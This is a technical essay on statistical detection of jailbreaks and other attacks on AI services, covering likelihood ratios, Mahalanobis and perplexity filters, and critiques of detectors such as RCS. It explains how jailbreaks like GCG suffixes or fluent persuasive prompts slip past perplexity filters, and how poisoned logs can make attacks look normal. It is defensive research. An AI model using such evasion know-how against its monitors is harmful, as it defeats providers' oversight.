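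Ignoring correlation can also make the test rank requests in the wrong order, which no threshold can correct. Suppose t follows N(0,1) whether or not there is an attack, but has a correlation of 0.8 with s in both cases. For example, t might measure technical vocabulary, which is equally common in attacks and ordinary requests but tends to raise s. On its own, t has a log-likelihood ratio that is always zero, so a service that adds ratios as if the signals were independent will ignore t and catch 37% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The correct log-likelihood ratio is about 5.6s − 4.4t − 5.6. It subtracts the part of s that technical vocabulary can explain, so the test catches 84% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

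### Limits on any detector

For any test, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate is the sum of p1(x) − p0(x) over the observations it flags, with each observation weighted by the probability that the test flags it. This sum is largest when the test flags exactly the observations that are more probable under an attack than without one. The maximum is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

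In the bell-curve example the distance is 0.68. A threshold at s = 1 attains it, since the detection rate is 84% and the false-alarm rate is 16%. Equivalently, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test on this score add up to at least 0.32. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) concludes more generally that every test must sometimes err unless the two distributions have essentially no overlap.

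At low false-alarm rates this bound is too generous. With α = 1% it allows a detection rate of 69%, although the best test on one score reaches only 37%. Tabri derives a family of sharper bounds by counting each false alarm λ times, where λ can be any number from zero upwards. For the bell curves, λ = 14.2 gives

detection rate ≤ 0.23 + 14.2 × false-alarm rate.

This line touches the ROC curve at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where it gives the correct limit of 37% on the detection rate. Lines for other values of λ touch the curve at other points, and together the lines give the best detection rate at every false-alarm rate.

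The signal sets these limits, so processing it further cannot overcome them. Aksoy and colleagues use a related result, the data-processing inequality, to show that the layers of a neural network cannot increase the relative entropy between two classes of input. To detect more, a provider has to record another signal or more observations.

Additional observations help according to Stein's lemma. If n observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, their log-likelihood ratios add up, and the average per observation settles near a fixed value as n grows. Under attack that value is the relative entropy D(p1‖p0). In normal use it is −D(p0‖p1), where

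D(p0‖p1) = the average of ln(p0(x)/p1(x)) in normal use.

Landsman (2026) proves in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* that at any fixed false-alarm rate between 0 and 1, the lowest possible miss probability shrinks roughly as exp(−n · D(p0‖p1)). More precisely, the logarithm of that probability, divided by n, tends to −D(p0‖p1).

D(p0‖p1) is an average over normal use because the test must not flag most ordinary sequences. For long sequences, nearly all ordinary ones have a total log-likelihood ratio close to −n · D(p0‖p1), so the threshold must be near that value. An attack then escapes detection only if it produces a sequence that looks ordinary. Each such sequence is about exp(−n · D(p0‖p1)) times as probable under attack as in normal use, so the same ratio holds for the whole set.

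Relative entropy generally changes when the two distributions are swapped. For the chat service's histograms, D(p0‖p1) is 1.48 and D(p1‖p0) is 1.75. For the two bell curves, both are 2. Aksoy and colleagues state Stein's lemma with the distributions swapped. This makes no difference in their own bell-curve example, but it would give the wrong exponent for the histograms.

Landsman uses a theorem of Hoeffding's to show that D(p1‖p0) limits how quickly a service can tighten its false-alarm rate as observations accumulate. Suppose the service wants its false-alarm rate to fall as exp(−rn). If r is below D(p1‖p0), the miss rate can still fall towards zero, though more slowly than under Stein's lemma. If r is above D(p1‖p0), the miss rate rises towards 100%. A service can instead balance its two error rates by minimizing their sum, a case Landsman analyzes with a theorem of Chernoff's. For the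 bell curves, that sum shrinks roughly as exp(−n/2).

Stein's lemma is a poor guide to actual miss rates when n is small. With ten independent scores and a 1% false-alarm rate, the exponent alone gives a miss probability of exp(−20), or about one in 485 million, while the exact figure is about one in 31,000. That is still excellent, but a provider that relied on the exponent would underestimate its miss rate by a factor of more than 10,000.

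Dependence between observations can do much more damage. *The Generalized Chernoff–Stein Lemma, Applications and Examples* (Abou Faycal, Fahs and Issa, 2025) extends the lemma to correlated observations by replacing n · D(p0‖p1) with the relative entropy of the whole sequence. The result requires this quantity to keep growing with n, and it may not. If every pair of bell-curve scores has a correlation of 0.5, the relative entropy of the sequence never exceeds 4, the value for two independent scores. The service then cannot catch more than 69% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, however many scores it collects. This is a concern for a provider that scores the same conversation with a dozen similar classifiers.

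### What the lemma assumes

The lemma requires both distributions to be known. Knowing only p0 does not justify flagging whatever is improbable in normal use. Neyman and Pearson reject the general idea that improbability alone counts against a hypothesis, since any exact value of a continuous measurement has probability zero. A test also needs an alternative under which the observation would be less surprising.

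The test can still be the best one when p1 is wrong. In the bell-curve example, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 2.33 whatever the mean under attack, and Neyman and Pearson show that the same test is best for every attack mean above 0. If the true mean is 1 instead of 2, the service is still using the best test, although it will catch only 9% of attacks. But if some attacks raise the score and others lower it, no single test is best against both kinds, because the best test against attacks that lower the score flags low values. With a mean of −2, the original test would catch fewer than one attack in 100,000.

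Both distributions must also stay fixed. If new customers such as the security consultancy move the ordinary scores from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1), the false-alarm rate at the old threshold rises from 1% to 3.4%. The attack distribution may also shift, because attackers who notice that they are being blocked can change their methods. The lemma assumes that p1 does not change in response to the test.

Even when both distributions are known and fixed, a test's error rates describe how it performs over many decisions. Neyman and Pearson wanted rules by which "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". An alarm from a test with a 1% false-alarm rate does not mean that an attack is 99% likely, because that probability also depends on how common attacks are.

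Finally, analysts must not use the scores to choose what to test. An analyst who tests only the highest-scoring of 100 conversations has in effect tested all 100, so the chance of a false alarm grows, as it does over the requests in a conversation.

The tester must set the number of observations in advance for the same reason. If a service repeats a 1% test after each request and acts on the first alarm, its overall false-alarm rate will usually be above 1%. A test designed for evidence that arrives gradually can keep the overall rate at 1%. However, as *The Type-II Error of Test Supermartingales* (2026) notes, its miss rate after any given number of observations cannot be lower than that of the best test designed for that number.

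## Estimating how the signals behave in normal use

The Neyman–Pearson lemma assumes p0 is known, but a provider must estimate it from a finite log of past traffic. This is fairly easy for one score but hard for a thousand numbers that vary together.

### One score

The chat service's histogram is the simplest estimate. Narrower bins follow the shape of the distribution more closely, but each contains fewer requests. Bins in the tail, where most attacks score, contain the fewest. A bin that receives one ordinary request in 100,000 has a 90% chance of being empty in a log of 10,000 requests, and an empty bin makes the estimated likelihood ratio infinite. Analysts often add a small count to every bin to keep the ratio finite, but in the far tail the ratio then depends mostly on the count they chose.

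A kernel density estimate replaces the bins with a small bump around each logged score:

p̂0(s) = (1/nh) · Σ K((s − sᵢ)/h).

Here s₁ to sₙ are the logged scores, K is the shape of the bump (often the N(0,1) curve) and h is its width. A small h gives a spiky estimate, and a large h blurs real detail. Beyond the highest logged score, the estimate depends more on the choice of K and h than on the data.

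Both methods become unreliable as the number of signals grows. Ten signals with five bins each make almost 9.8 million cells, nearly all of them empty. For a smooth density of k signals, the mean squared error of a kernel estimate shrinks roughly as n^(−4/(4+k)), where n is the number of samples. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 18 times as much data with one signal and a million times as much with twenty.

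### Activations

For activation vectors, engineers usually assume a shape instead of learning one. They fit a multivariate bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measure how far a new vector x lies from the centre by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The Mahalanobis distance d measures how far a signal vector x is from the mean in normal use, with each direction measured in units of its usual spread. Under a Gaussian density p0 fitted to normal use, ln p0(x) is a constant minus d²/2, so flagging large distances is the same as flagging low density.

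The fit needs far less data than a histogram, but it still needs a lot. A vector of 4,096 numbers has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are no more logged vectors than dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, so Σ has no inverse. Projecting the vectors onto fewer dimensions or adding a small constant to every variance can fix this. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does both, then compares the distance from ordinary instructions with the distance from malicious ones.

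Even an invertible covariance matrix can give misleading distances. Suppose a provider fits a 100-dimensional bell curve to 200 logged vectors that were drawn from one. The logged vectors have an average d² of about 100, but new ordinary vectors average about 204, because the fit has adapted to chance variation in the sample. A threshold that flags 1% of the logged vectors would flag nearly all new ordinary traffic. The provider therefore needs a calibration set, which is ordinary data held out from the fit and used only to set the threshold.

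In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a Mahalanobis detector against 40 attack methods on five open language models. They fitted the detector to benign activations only, ran it alongside a classifier trained on attacks, and raised an alarm if either fired. Against attack methods absent from the classifier's training data, the classifier alone detected 78.4% of attacks and the pair detected 81.1%. The attackers did not try to evade the monitor.

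The normal data had to come from the monitored model. When Guo and colleagues withheld a whole category of attacks, the detector still detected 78.1% of attacks. When the researchers also moved the detector to another model without recalibrating it, detection fell to 5.0%.

### The hidden alternative

A one-class detector is fitted only to normal data and flags an observation x when p0(x) falls below a cutoff. This rule still relies on an assumption about attacks, even though p1 does not appear in it.

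Suppose attacks are spread evenly over the possible observations, so that p1(x) equals a constant u. The likelihood ratio is then u/p0(x), which exceeds η exactly when p0(x) is below u/η. Flagging observations where p0 is low is therefore the likelihood-ratio test for such attacks. It is also the best test for any other p1 where the ratio always rises as p0 falls, such as when p0 and p1 are bell curves with the same centre and p1 is wider. For other attacks, it detects less than the provider could if it knew p1.

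For a score that follows N(0,1) in normal use and N(2,1) under attack, a one-class detector flags extreme values on both sides. At a 1% false-alarm rate it catches 28% of attacks, against 37% for the likelihood-ratio test. Now suppose the provider adds independent signals that also follow N(0,1) but that the attack leaves unchanged. The likelihood-ratio test ignores them, whereas the Mahalanobis distance adds their noise to its total:

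| Number of signals | Detection by Mahalanobis distance | Detection by likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 37% |
| 10 | 8% | 37% |
| 100 | 2% | 37% |

These figures assume that the provider knows p0 exactly, so more logs would not help.

Whether a density is flat also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the time between an account's requests follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 seconds, so its density at x seconds is exp(−x/100)/100. A service could record the time itself or its natural logarithm. The density of the logarithm is x times the density of the time, because equal steps in the logarithm cover longer stretches of time as x grows.

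| Gap between requests | Density per second | Density per unit of ln(seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.0090 | 0.090 |
| 100 seconds | 0.0037 | 0.37 |

The 100-second gap is more unusual than the 10-second gap on the first scale and less unusual on the second. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector using the first scale flags only gaps longer than about 460 seconds, while one using the second flags gaps longer than about 660 seconds or shorter than about 0.9 seconds. Only the second detector would flag a script that sends a query every half second.

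p0 is correct in both detectors, but the first relies on the implicit assumption that attackers' gaps are spread evenly over seconds, and the second on the assumption that they are spread evenly over orders of magnitude. Changing the scale does not affect a likelihood ratio, because it multiplies p1 and p0 by the same factor.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that an invertible change of coordinates can make the density of almost any continuous distribution constant, so that no observation looks unusual. Another such change can give each observation an arbitrary density, and can even reverse the original ranking. All these versions contain the same information, yet a density threshold flags different observations in each.

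Good engineers choose coordinates deliberately, picking signals on which attacks stand out. This choice builds in assumptions about attacks that p1 would otherwise supply. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating such prior knowledge openly.

### Perplexity filters

For text, a language model can supply p0. It gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole prompt. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token, where the average is geometric:

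perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

A provider can use an existing language model and needs its own logs only to set the threshold. But the model's probabilities reflect its training text rather than the provider's traffic, so source code, pasted data and less common languages may all have high perplexity without being attacks.

Text is discrete, so the argument about coordinates does not apply directly, but a perplexity test still implicitly assumes a distribution of attacks. If attackers chose each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, the log-likelihood ratio for a prompt of n tokens would be n · (ln perplexity − ln V). Flagging high perplexity is therefore the best test against random strings among prompts of the same length.

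GCG, an automated attack, uses a model's gradients to find a suffix that makes the model comply. The suffix usually looks like gibberish, so its perplexity is high, but a long prompt can hide this. Suppose ordinary text has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of about 8,100. Adding the suffix to 20 ordinary tokens raises the perplexity of the whole prompt to about 400, but adding it to 180 ordinary tokens raises it only to about 36. Measuring perplexity in short windows makes the suffix stand out again, but each window adds another chance of a false alarm.

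Fluent attacks are a more basic problem. A role-play story or a polite argument has about the same perplexity as an ordinary request, so no threshold separates them. This is why Chen and colleagues found that perplexity was no better than guessing at detecting one group of hand-written jailbreaks.

Attackers can write fluent prompts without losing effectiveness. Across the five models that Guo and colleagues attacked, GCG succeeded in 32.8% of cases on average, while PAP, which rewrites a request in persuasive prose, succeeded in 53.0%. A perplexity filter takes little compute and still helps against gibberish, but a provider should not expect it to stop much else.

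### Foreign data that look more normal than normal data

Deep generative models seemed to offer a way around the problem of dimension, because a large neural network can learn a density for whole images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether such densities could be used to detect data from a different source. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Then they gave it images of house numbers from another collection, SVHN.

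Glow assigned the house numbers a higher density than the photographs. In bits per dimension, where lower means more probable, new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect, and stopping training early did not help. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign the photographs a higher density.

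Part of the reason is that some data are simply less varied than others. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) uses a decomposition that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. Let q be the fitted model and H the entropy of a distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. Then

(average of ln q over normal data) − (average of ln q over foreign data) = H(p1) − H(p0) + D(p1‖q) − D(p0‖q).

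If the model is perfect, q equals p0 and the last term vanishes. Even then, the foreign data get the higher density on average whenever their entropy is more than D(p1‖p0) below that of the normal data.

If 100 independent signals follow N(0,1) in normal use, and foreign data have the same mean but half the standard deviation, the foreign entropy is 69.3 nats lower and the relative entropy D(p1‖p0) is 31.8 nats. Under the normal-use distribution p0, the foreign data therefore have a log-density 37.5 nats higher on average than normal data. A detector that flags low density at a 1% false-alarm rate misses practically all the foreign data. The likelihood-ratio test catches practically all of it by flagging vectors that lie too close to the centre. Cipher prompts evade perplexity filters in much the same way.

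One remedy is a typicality test, which flags log-densities that are unusually high or unusually low. It would work in this example, but it cannot detect foreign data whose log-density is ordinary. Le Lan and Dinh show that it too depends on the choice of coordinates.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed dividing by a second model. They noticed that simple background features dominated the density. For images of clothing and handwritten digits, the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood. They therefore trained a background model on copies of the normal data in which they had replaced some values at random, commonly 10% to 20%. This damages the content of an image but preserves its general statistics. Their score is

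ln p(x) − ln p_background(x),

and a low score suggests foreign data. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.095 with the plain likelihood to 0.931. On DNA from newly discovered classes of bacteria it rose from 0.626 to 0.755, which is still far from reliable, though the Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.525.

The background model stands in for the lemma's p1. It replaces the flat alternative with a more plausible one, data with ordinary background statistics and scrambled content. Ren and colleagues also used some knowledge of foreign data, since they tuned the background model on other foreign examples, such as grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

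A stand-in works only as far as it resembles the real alternative. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that methods trained on perturbed inputs fail on certain foreign datasets. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reproduced the original reversal with Glow and found it strongest when the training images were more complex than the foreign ones, as the entropy argument suggests.

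Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews two explanations: errors in estimating the density, and the dominance of low-level features that many datasets share. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) notes that these models almost never generate the foreign images to which they assign high likelihood. A region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if it is thin enough. Combining the likelihood with an estimate of the local dimension clearly improved detection in that paper.

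Better density models are unlikely to solve the problem on their own. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately worsened the fit of the Gaussian behind the Mahalanobis method, by moving its covariance towards that of independent signals with equal variance. Detection of foreign data improved at every step. I take this as good evidence that fit to normal data and usefulness against attacks are separate properties, as the hidden alternative predicts.

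### Normal use is a mixture

Ordinary traffic comes from many groups, including programmers, students, speakers of different languages and customers who run scripted evaluations with thousands of nearly identical prompts. If group i sends a share wᵢ of the traffic and has its own distribution pᵢ, then

p0(x) = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ(x), and the false-alarm rate is Σ wᵢ · αᵢ,

where αᵢ is the rate at which the test flags that group.

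A single bell curve can fit such a mixture badly. If half the ordinary scores follow N(−3,1) and half follow N(3,1), the fitted curve peaks at 0, so a score of 0 looks as normal as possible. The true density at 0 is about 45 times lower than at either of the true peaks, yet an attack that produced scores near 0 would pass unnoticed.

Each group's share of traffic also changes, even when its behavior stays the same. Suppose scripted evaluations make up 2% of traffic, and the test flags 25% of them but only 0.5% of everything else. The overall false-alarm rate is 0.99%. If a large customer joins and evaluations grow to 6% of traffic, the rate roughly doubles to 1.97%. A new product or newly supported language adds a group for which the provider has no logs.

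Guo and colleagues included deliberately difficult groups in their benign test data, such as encoded text, long passages and discussions of security. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1% and got between 0.46% and 1.55%, depending on the model. These rates are reasonably close to the target, but they were measured on fixed groups in a laboratory, and in live traffic the share of each group would also change.

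### How the logs can mislead

Sampling error comes from having too few logs. If a provider sets its threshold so that 10 of 10,000 logged requests exceed it, the true false-alarm rate is probably between 0.05% and 0.17%. The true rate is about as likely to be above 0.1% as below it, and the range narrows as the log grows. Near-duplicate requests add little information, so a million logged prompts from a few scripts may be only as informative as a few thousand independent ones.

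If the logs don't represent normal use, collecting more of the same kind won't correct the resulting error. The false-alarm rate will be higher than intended if the logs lack a group that scores high, and lower than intended if they contain too much of one. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* when they assembled benign prompts and jailbreaks from 2023. One source took its benign examples from internet forums devoted largely to role play. The researchers discarded those examples and used WildChat, a record of real conversations with a public chatbot, instead.

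Drift makes a good estimate go out of date. Drift matters more at low false-alarm rates because the threshold lies further out in the tail. In the bell-curve example, the shift of half a standard deviation that raised a 1% false-alarm rate to 3.4% would raise a 0.1% rate to 0.48%, almost five times its target. Even smaller shifts matter for a monitor that judges whole weeks of traffic.

Measurements of drift often mix changes in ordinary use with changes in attacks. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They plot the false-alarm rate over the same period but describe it only as relatively low. The study clearly shows that jailbreaks changed, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary use was fairly stable. A provider can measure its own benign drift by re-estimating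 the score distribution each month from traffic that people have checked.

Finally, the logs may already contain unlabelled attacks. This accidental contamination raises the threshold, which pushes the true false-alarm rate below its target and also lowers the detection rate. Suppose 1% of the log consists of attacks whose scores follow N(2,1), and the provider picks the threshold that flags 0.1% of the log. Attacks make up almost three quarters of the flagged entries. The true false-alarm rate is then 0.03%, and the detection rate is 7% instead of the 14% it would be with an attack-free log. The provider might easily mistake the low number of alarms for a good sign.

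Contamination on this scale is realistic. WildChat had no filter, so Piet and colleagues ran its prompts through a model and read the 1,200 that produced toxic answers. They found 54 jailbreaks, which left 19,650 prompts that they treated as benign. The jailbreaks made up only 0.27% of the log, but a false-alarm rate of 0.1% allows 20 alarms in a log of this size. If a detector had ranked all 54 jailbreaks above every benign prompt, a threshold set on the uncleaned log would have caught 20 and missed 34. The log may have contained more jailbreaks, since this search could not find those that failed to produce a toxic answer.

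If the hidden attacks follow the same distribution p1 as the attacks the provider wants to catch, the likelihood ratio still ranks requests correctly and only the threshold is wrong. Hidden attacks can degrade a one-class detector more, because a cluster of similar attacks in the logs raises the estimated density around it and makes later copies look normal. An attacker who can write to the logs could create such a cluster deliberately.

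Deleting the most suspicious entries is a risky remedy because it can make the threshold too low. If a log contains no attacks and the provider removes the top 1% of scores as a precaution, a threshold that flags 1% of the remaining entries will flag about 2% of ordinary traffic.

Frequent retraining reduces drift but can reintroduce contamination. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week, using its own predictions as labels. Starting from a month of human-labelled data, it detected 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, as good as retraining with human labels throughout. Starting from a single week, it could not reach a 0.1% false-alarm rate. At 0.3%, it detected 97.3%, compared with 99.8% with human labels. Self-labelling worked here because the jailbreaks changed slowly. If such a detector misses a new kind of attack, it will label those prompts as normal use for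 the next round of training.

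## Turning examples of attacks into a likelihood ratio

A provider can estimate p0 from logs of ordinary traffic, but the likelihood ratio also requires p1, the density of attacks. A one-class detector makes an implicit assumption about p1. A provider that has examples of attacks can instead estimate the ratio from those examples and the logs, without estimating either density.

### Where the examples come from

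In a red-team exercise, the provider hires or invites testers to attack its own system, so their attacks target the right model with the right defences in place. But the organizers choose the targets, and a few persistent testers may send most of the queries, so the sample can overrepresent those testers' favourite methods.

Public benchmarks are varied and easy to obtain, but researchers decide how many attacks of each kind to include. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 1,000 attacks: 300 from AdvBench (a list of harmful requests), 150 from a collection of jailbreaks found in the wild, and 550 from JailbreakV-28K (attacks that combine text and images). Suppose that only 5% of the attacks on a real service combine text and images. For inputs that only these attacks produce,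 the estimated p1 and the likelihood ratio would be 11 times what they should be. For inputs that only the other attacks produce, both would be about half what they should be.

Programs can also generate attacks. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) uses a dataset made by applying published attack methods to a common list of harmful requests. The dataset keeps an attack only if a second model rated the target model's answer as both helpful and harmful, so its p1 describes successful attacks on one model. It also leaves out harmless prompts that the target model refused. Those are probably among the harmless prompts that look most like attacks, so a false-alarm rate measured on the rest is likely to be too low.

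Confirmed incidents come from real attackers, but only from those the provider caught. In the bell-curve example, where scores follow N(0,1) in normal use and N(2,1) under attack, suppose staff investigate only scores above 2.33. The 63% of attacks that score lower never enter the sample. A new detector trained on these incidents could learn that a low score rules out an attack, and would then miss the same attacks as the old monitor.

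The two samples may also differ in ways unrelated to attacks. If every attack comes from a benchmark written in clean English and every ordinary request comes from customer logs with more spelling mistakes, a misspelling will count as evidence that a request is not an attack.

### Learning the ratio with a classifier

Suppose a share π of the training examples are attacks. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an example with signal x is an attack is

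c(x) = π · p1(x) / (π · p1(x) + (1 − π) · p0(x)).

The odds of an attack are c(x) divided by 1 − c(x). The denominators cancel, which leaves

c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = π/(1 − π) · p1(x)/p0(x).

The odds are therefore the likelihood ratio times the odds in the training set. A provider that knows c(x) can recover the ratio by multiplying the odds by (1 − π)/π.

Ordinary classifier training aims at c(x). It usually minimizes the log loss, which is −ln q for an attack and −ln(1 − q) for a normal example when the classifier gives a probability q of attack. Among examples with the same signal x, the average loss is

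−c(x) · ln q − (1 − c(x)) · ln(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = c(x). With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the output approaches c(x).

The ratio can be much simpler than the densities. In the bell-curve example, its logarithm is 2s − 2, which is linear in s. If the provider adds 99 independent signals that attacks don't affect, p0 becomes a density in 100 dimensions, but the log-likelihood ratio is still 2s − 2. A classifier only has to learn which signal matters and how much.

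A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are attacks. Calibration guarantees the correct likelihood ratio for the classifier's *output*. This equals the ratio for x only if the classifier has used everything in x that separates attacks from normal use. A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs π is perfectly calibrated, but the formula then gives a ratio of 1 for every input.

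### Removing the class balance

The detector in *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) illustrates the correction clearly. It stores the activations of about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious training examples. For a new input, it finds the nearest stored activations at each of several layers and computes the share that are malicious. Near a point x, the expected number of malicious neighbours is proportional to 20,000 · p1(x) and the expected number of benign ones to 45,000 · p0(x), so the share estimates c(x).

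The training odds are 20,000 to 45,000, so the likelihood ratio is the odds among the neighbours times 2.25. If one live request in 1,000 is an attack, multiplying the ratio by 1/999 gives the live odds:

| Share of malicious neighbours | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack in live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 20 | 2% |
| 99% | 223 | 18% |

If half of a request's neighbours are attacks, that is mild evidence that the request is an attack too, because attacks make up only 31% of the training set. Even among live requests with 90% attacks as neighbours, 98% would be harmless.

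Azov and colleagues average the shares over several layers and compare the average with a threshold. This rule needs no correction for class balance, because class balance does not affect the ranking. The correction matters when reading the score as a probability or adding its logarithm to another signal's.

The number of neighbours also limits how large a ratio the method can measure. With 50 neighbours at one layer, the highest malicious share below 100% is 49 out of 50, which gives a ratio of 110. When the evidence is stronger, all 50 neighbours tend to be malicious and the estimate becomes infinite. In the bell-curve example, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% requires a threshold of about 230, but this method could not distinguish a ratio of 230 from one of 1,000.

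### What poor calibration spoils

Suppose a classifier is overconfident and doubles every log-likelihood ratio. A true ratio of 20 then appears as 400. The ranking of requests is unchanged, so a threshold chosen from held-out scores still works. But if one request in 1,000 is an attack, the calculated probability that this request is an attack is 29%, when the true probability is 2%.

The distortion also makes the provider catch fewer attacks when it combines signals. If two independent scores, s and t, each follow the bell-curve example, the correct sum s + t catches 69% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. If an overconfident classifier doubles the first log-ratio, the provider effectively uses 2s + t, which catches 64% at the same false-alarm rate.

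Estimated ratios rank inputs in the correct order only if the error is the same for all inputs with the same true ratio. A classifier that is overconfident about prompts in one language and underconfident in another will rank some harmless prompts above some attacks, and a single threshold cannot correct this.

### Representational Contrastive Scoring

Hua and colleagues estimate the ratio from two fitted distributions instead of from a classifier's output. Their method, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), detects jailbreaks of models that accept both text and images. They tested it on three small open models, including LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL.

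The method first selects a layer. To do this, the researchers ran 100 pairs of almost identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless, through each model. Because the prompts were so similar, a layer could not score well just by separating topics. At each layer they measured the gap between the two classes, how tightly each class clustered, and the distance between the class centres relative to the spread within the classes. They averaged these measures, and layers in the middle of the network scored best, such as layers 14 to 16 of LLaVA's 32.

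RCS next takes the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins to answer, and uses a small neural network to reduce it from 4,096 numbers to 256. Training pulls examples from the same dataset together, pushes different datasets apart, and moves the centre of the attacks away from the centre of the benign examples. On LLaVA, the version of RCS that uses Mahalanobis distances had an AUROC of 0.986 with this network and 0.950 without it.

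That version fits one bell curve to each training dataset in the 256-dimensional space. Its score for a projected vector z is

(distance to the nearest benign cluster) − (distance to the nearest malicious cluster).

A high score means that z lies closer to known attacks than to known benign examples. The nearest-neighbour version does not assume Gaussian distributions. It scales every vector to the same length, and its score is the distance from z to the 50th nearest benign example minus the distance from z to the 50th nearest attack.

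Hua and colleagues tested the value of attack examples by comparing RCS with JailDAM, which learns only from benign data. JailDAM trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and tries to reconstruct it, and flags inputs that it reconstructs badly. JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.913 when the benign test examples came from the same collection as its training data. The AUROC fell to 0.706 when the researchers added harmless plain text instructions and medical images with questions. The medical examples had about the same reconstruction error as the attacks.

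The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on attacks and used the difference between the two reconstruction errors as the score. On their main benchmark, this raised JailDAM's AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. Both versions used the same input features, so the comparison is good evidence that the attack examples helped. The Mahalanobis version of RCS did even better, but it also uses LLaVA's internal activations, so attack examples explain only part of its advantage over JailDAM.

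Attack examples make less difference when the benign test data resemble the benign training data. On JailDAM's original test, a plain Mahalanobis detector using LLaVA's activations and no attack examples had an AUROC of 0.994.

### How close the RCS score is to a likelihood ratio

Hua and colleagues say that their Mahalanobis score is "monotonically related" to the true log-likelihood ratio, meaning that the two would rank inputs in the same order. The exact formula for two bell curves provides a check. If d0 and d1 are the Mahalanobis distances from z to the benign and malicious centres, and Σ0 and Σ1 are the covariance matrices, then

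ln(p1(z)/p0(z)) = ½ · (d0² − d1²) + ½ · ln(|Σ0|/|Σ1|).

The determinant |Σ| measures how much volume the cluster fills. RCS uses d0 − d1, which omits the squares and the determinants.

When the covariances are equal, any signal that attacks leave unchanged adds the same amount to d0² and d1², so subtracting one from the other cancels that signal's noise. In the earlier example with 99 uninformative signals, a detector that uses this difference therefore catches 37% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 2% for the one-class detector.

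When there are few signals, leaving out the squares can change the result a lot. For the single bell-curve score, d0 is |s| and d1 is |s − 2|. Between 0 and 2 their difference is 2s − 2, which is exactly the log-likelihood ratio, but above 2 it is always 2. A threshold of 2.33 on s gives a 1% false-alarm rate and catches 37% of attacks. The RCS score can't apply that threshold because it is the same for every s above 2, where 2.3% of ordinary requests lie. To stay at 1%, the service would have to flag a random 44% of requests with s above 2, and it would catch only 22% of attacks.

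The loss nearly disappears with 256 independent signals. Ordinary variation then keeps both distances near 16, so d0² − d1² is close to 32 · (d0 − d1), and the two scores rank inputs in almost the same order. Hua and colleagues argue that the projection concentrates the information about safety in a few dimensions. If so, leaving the distances unsquared could matter more.

With one benign and one malicious cluster, the determinant term is the same for every input and affects only the threshold. RCS has several clusters of each kind, so the term would also affect how inputs are ranked. Suppose one malicious cluster has a standard deviation 10% larger than another's in all 256 directions. At the same Mahalanobis distance from the centre, the wider cluster's log-density is lower by 256 · ln 1.1, or about 24. RCS leaves out this difference and the share of attacks that each cluster contributes.

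The covariance matrices are uncertain as well. Two of the training datasets have 150 and 218 examples, fewer than the 256 dimensions, so their sample covariance matrices have no inverse. RCS therefore mixes each covariance matrix with one that has equal variance in every direction. This makes the distances computable, but the fitted bell curve then matches the data less closely.

The nearest-neighbour version has a similar problem. If r0 and r1 are the distances from an input to its 50th nearest benign and 50th nearest malicious examples, and the two samples are equally large, the estimated log-likelihood ratio in D dimensions is D · ln(r0/r1). RCS uses r0 − r1 instead. Hua and colleagues justify this by noting that the logarithm is an increasing function, but replacing ln r0 − ln r1 with r0 − r1 can change how inputs rank. An input with distances r0 = 0.4 and r1 = 0.2 has a ratio r0/r1 of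 2 and an RCS score of 0.2. Another with r0 = 1.0 and r1 = 0.7 has a lower ratio, about 1.4, but a higher score, 0.3.

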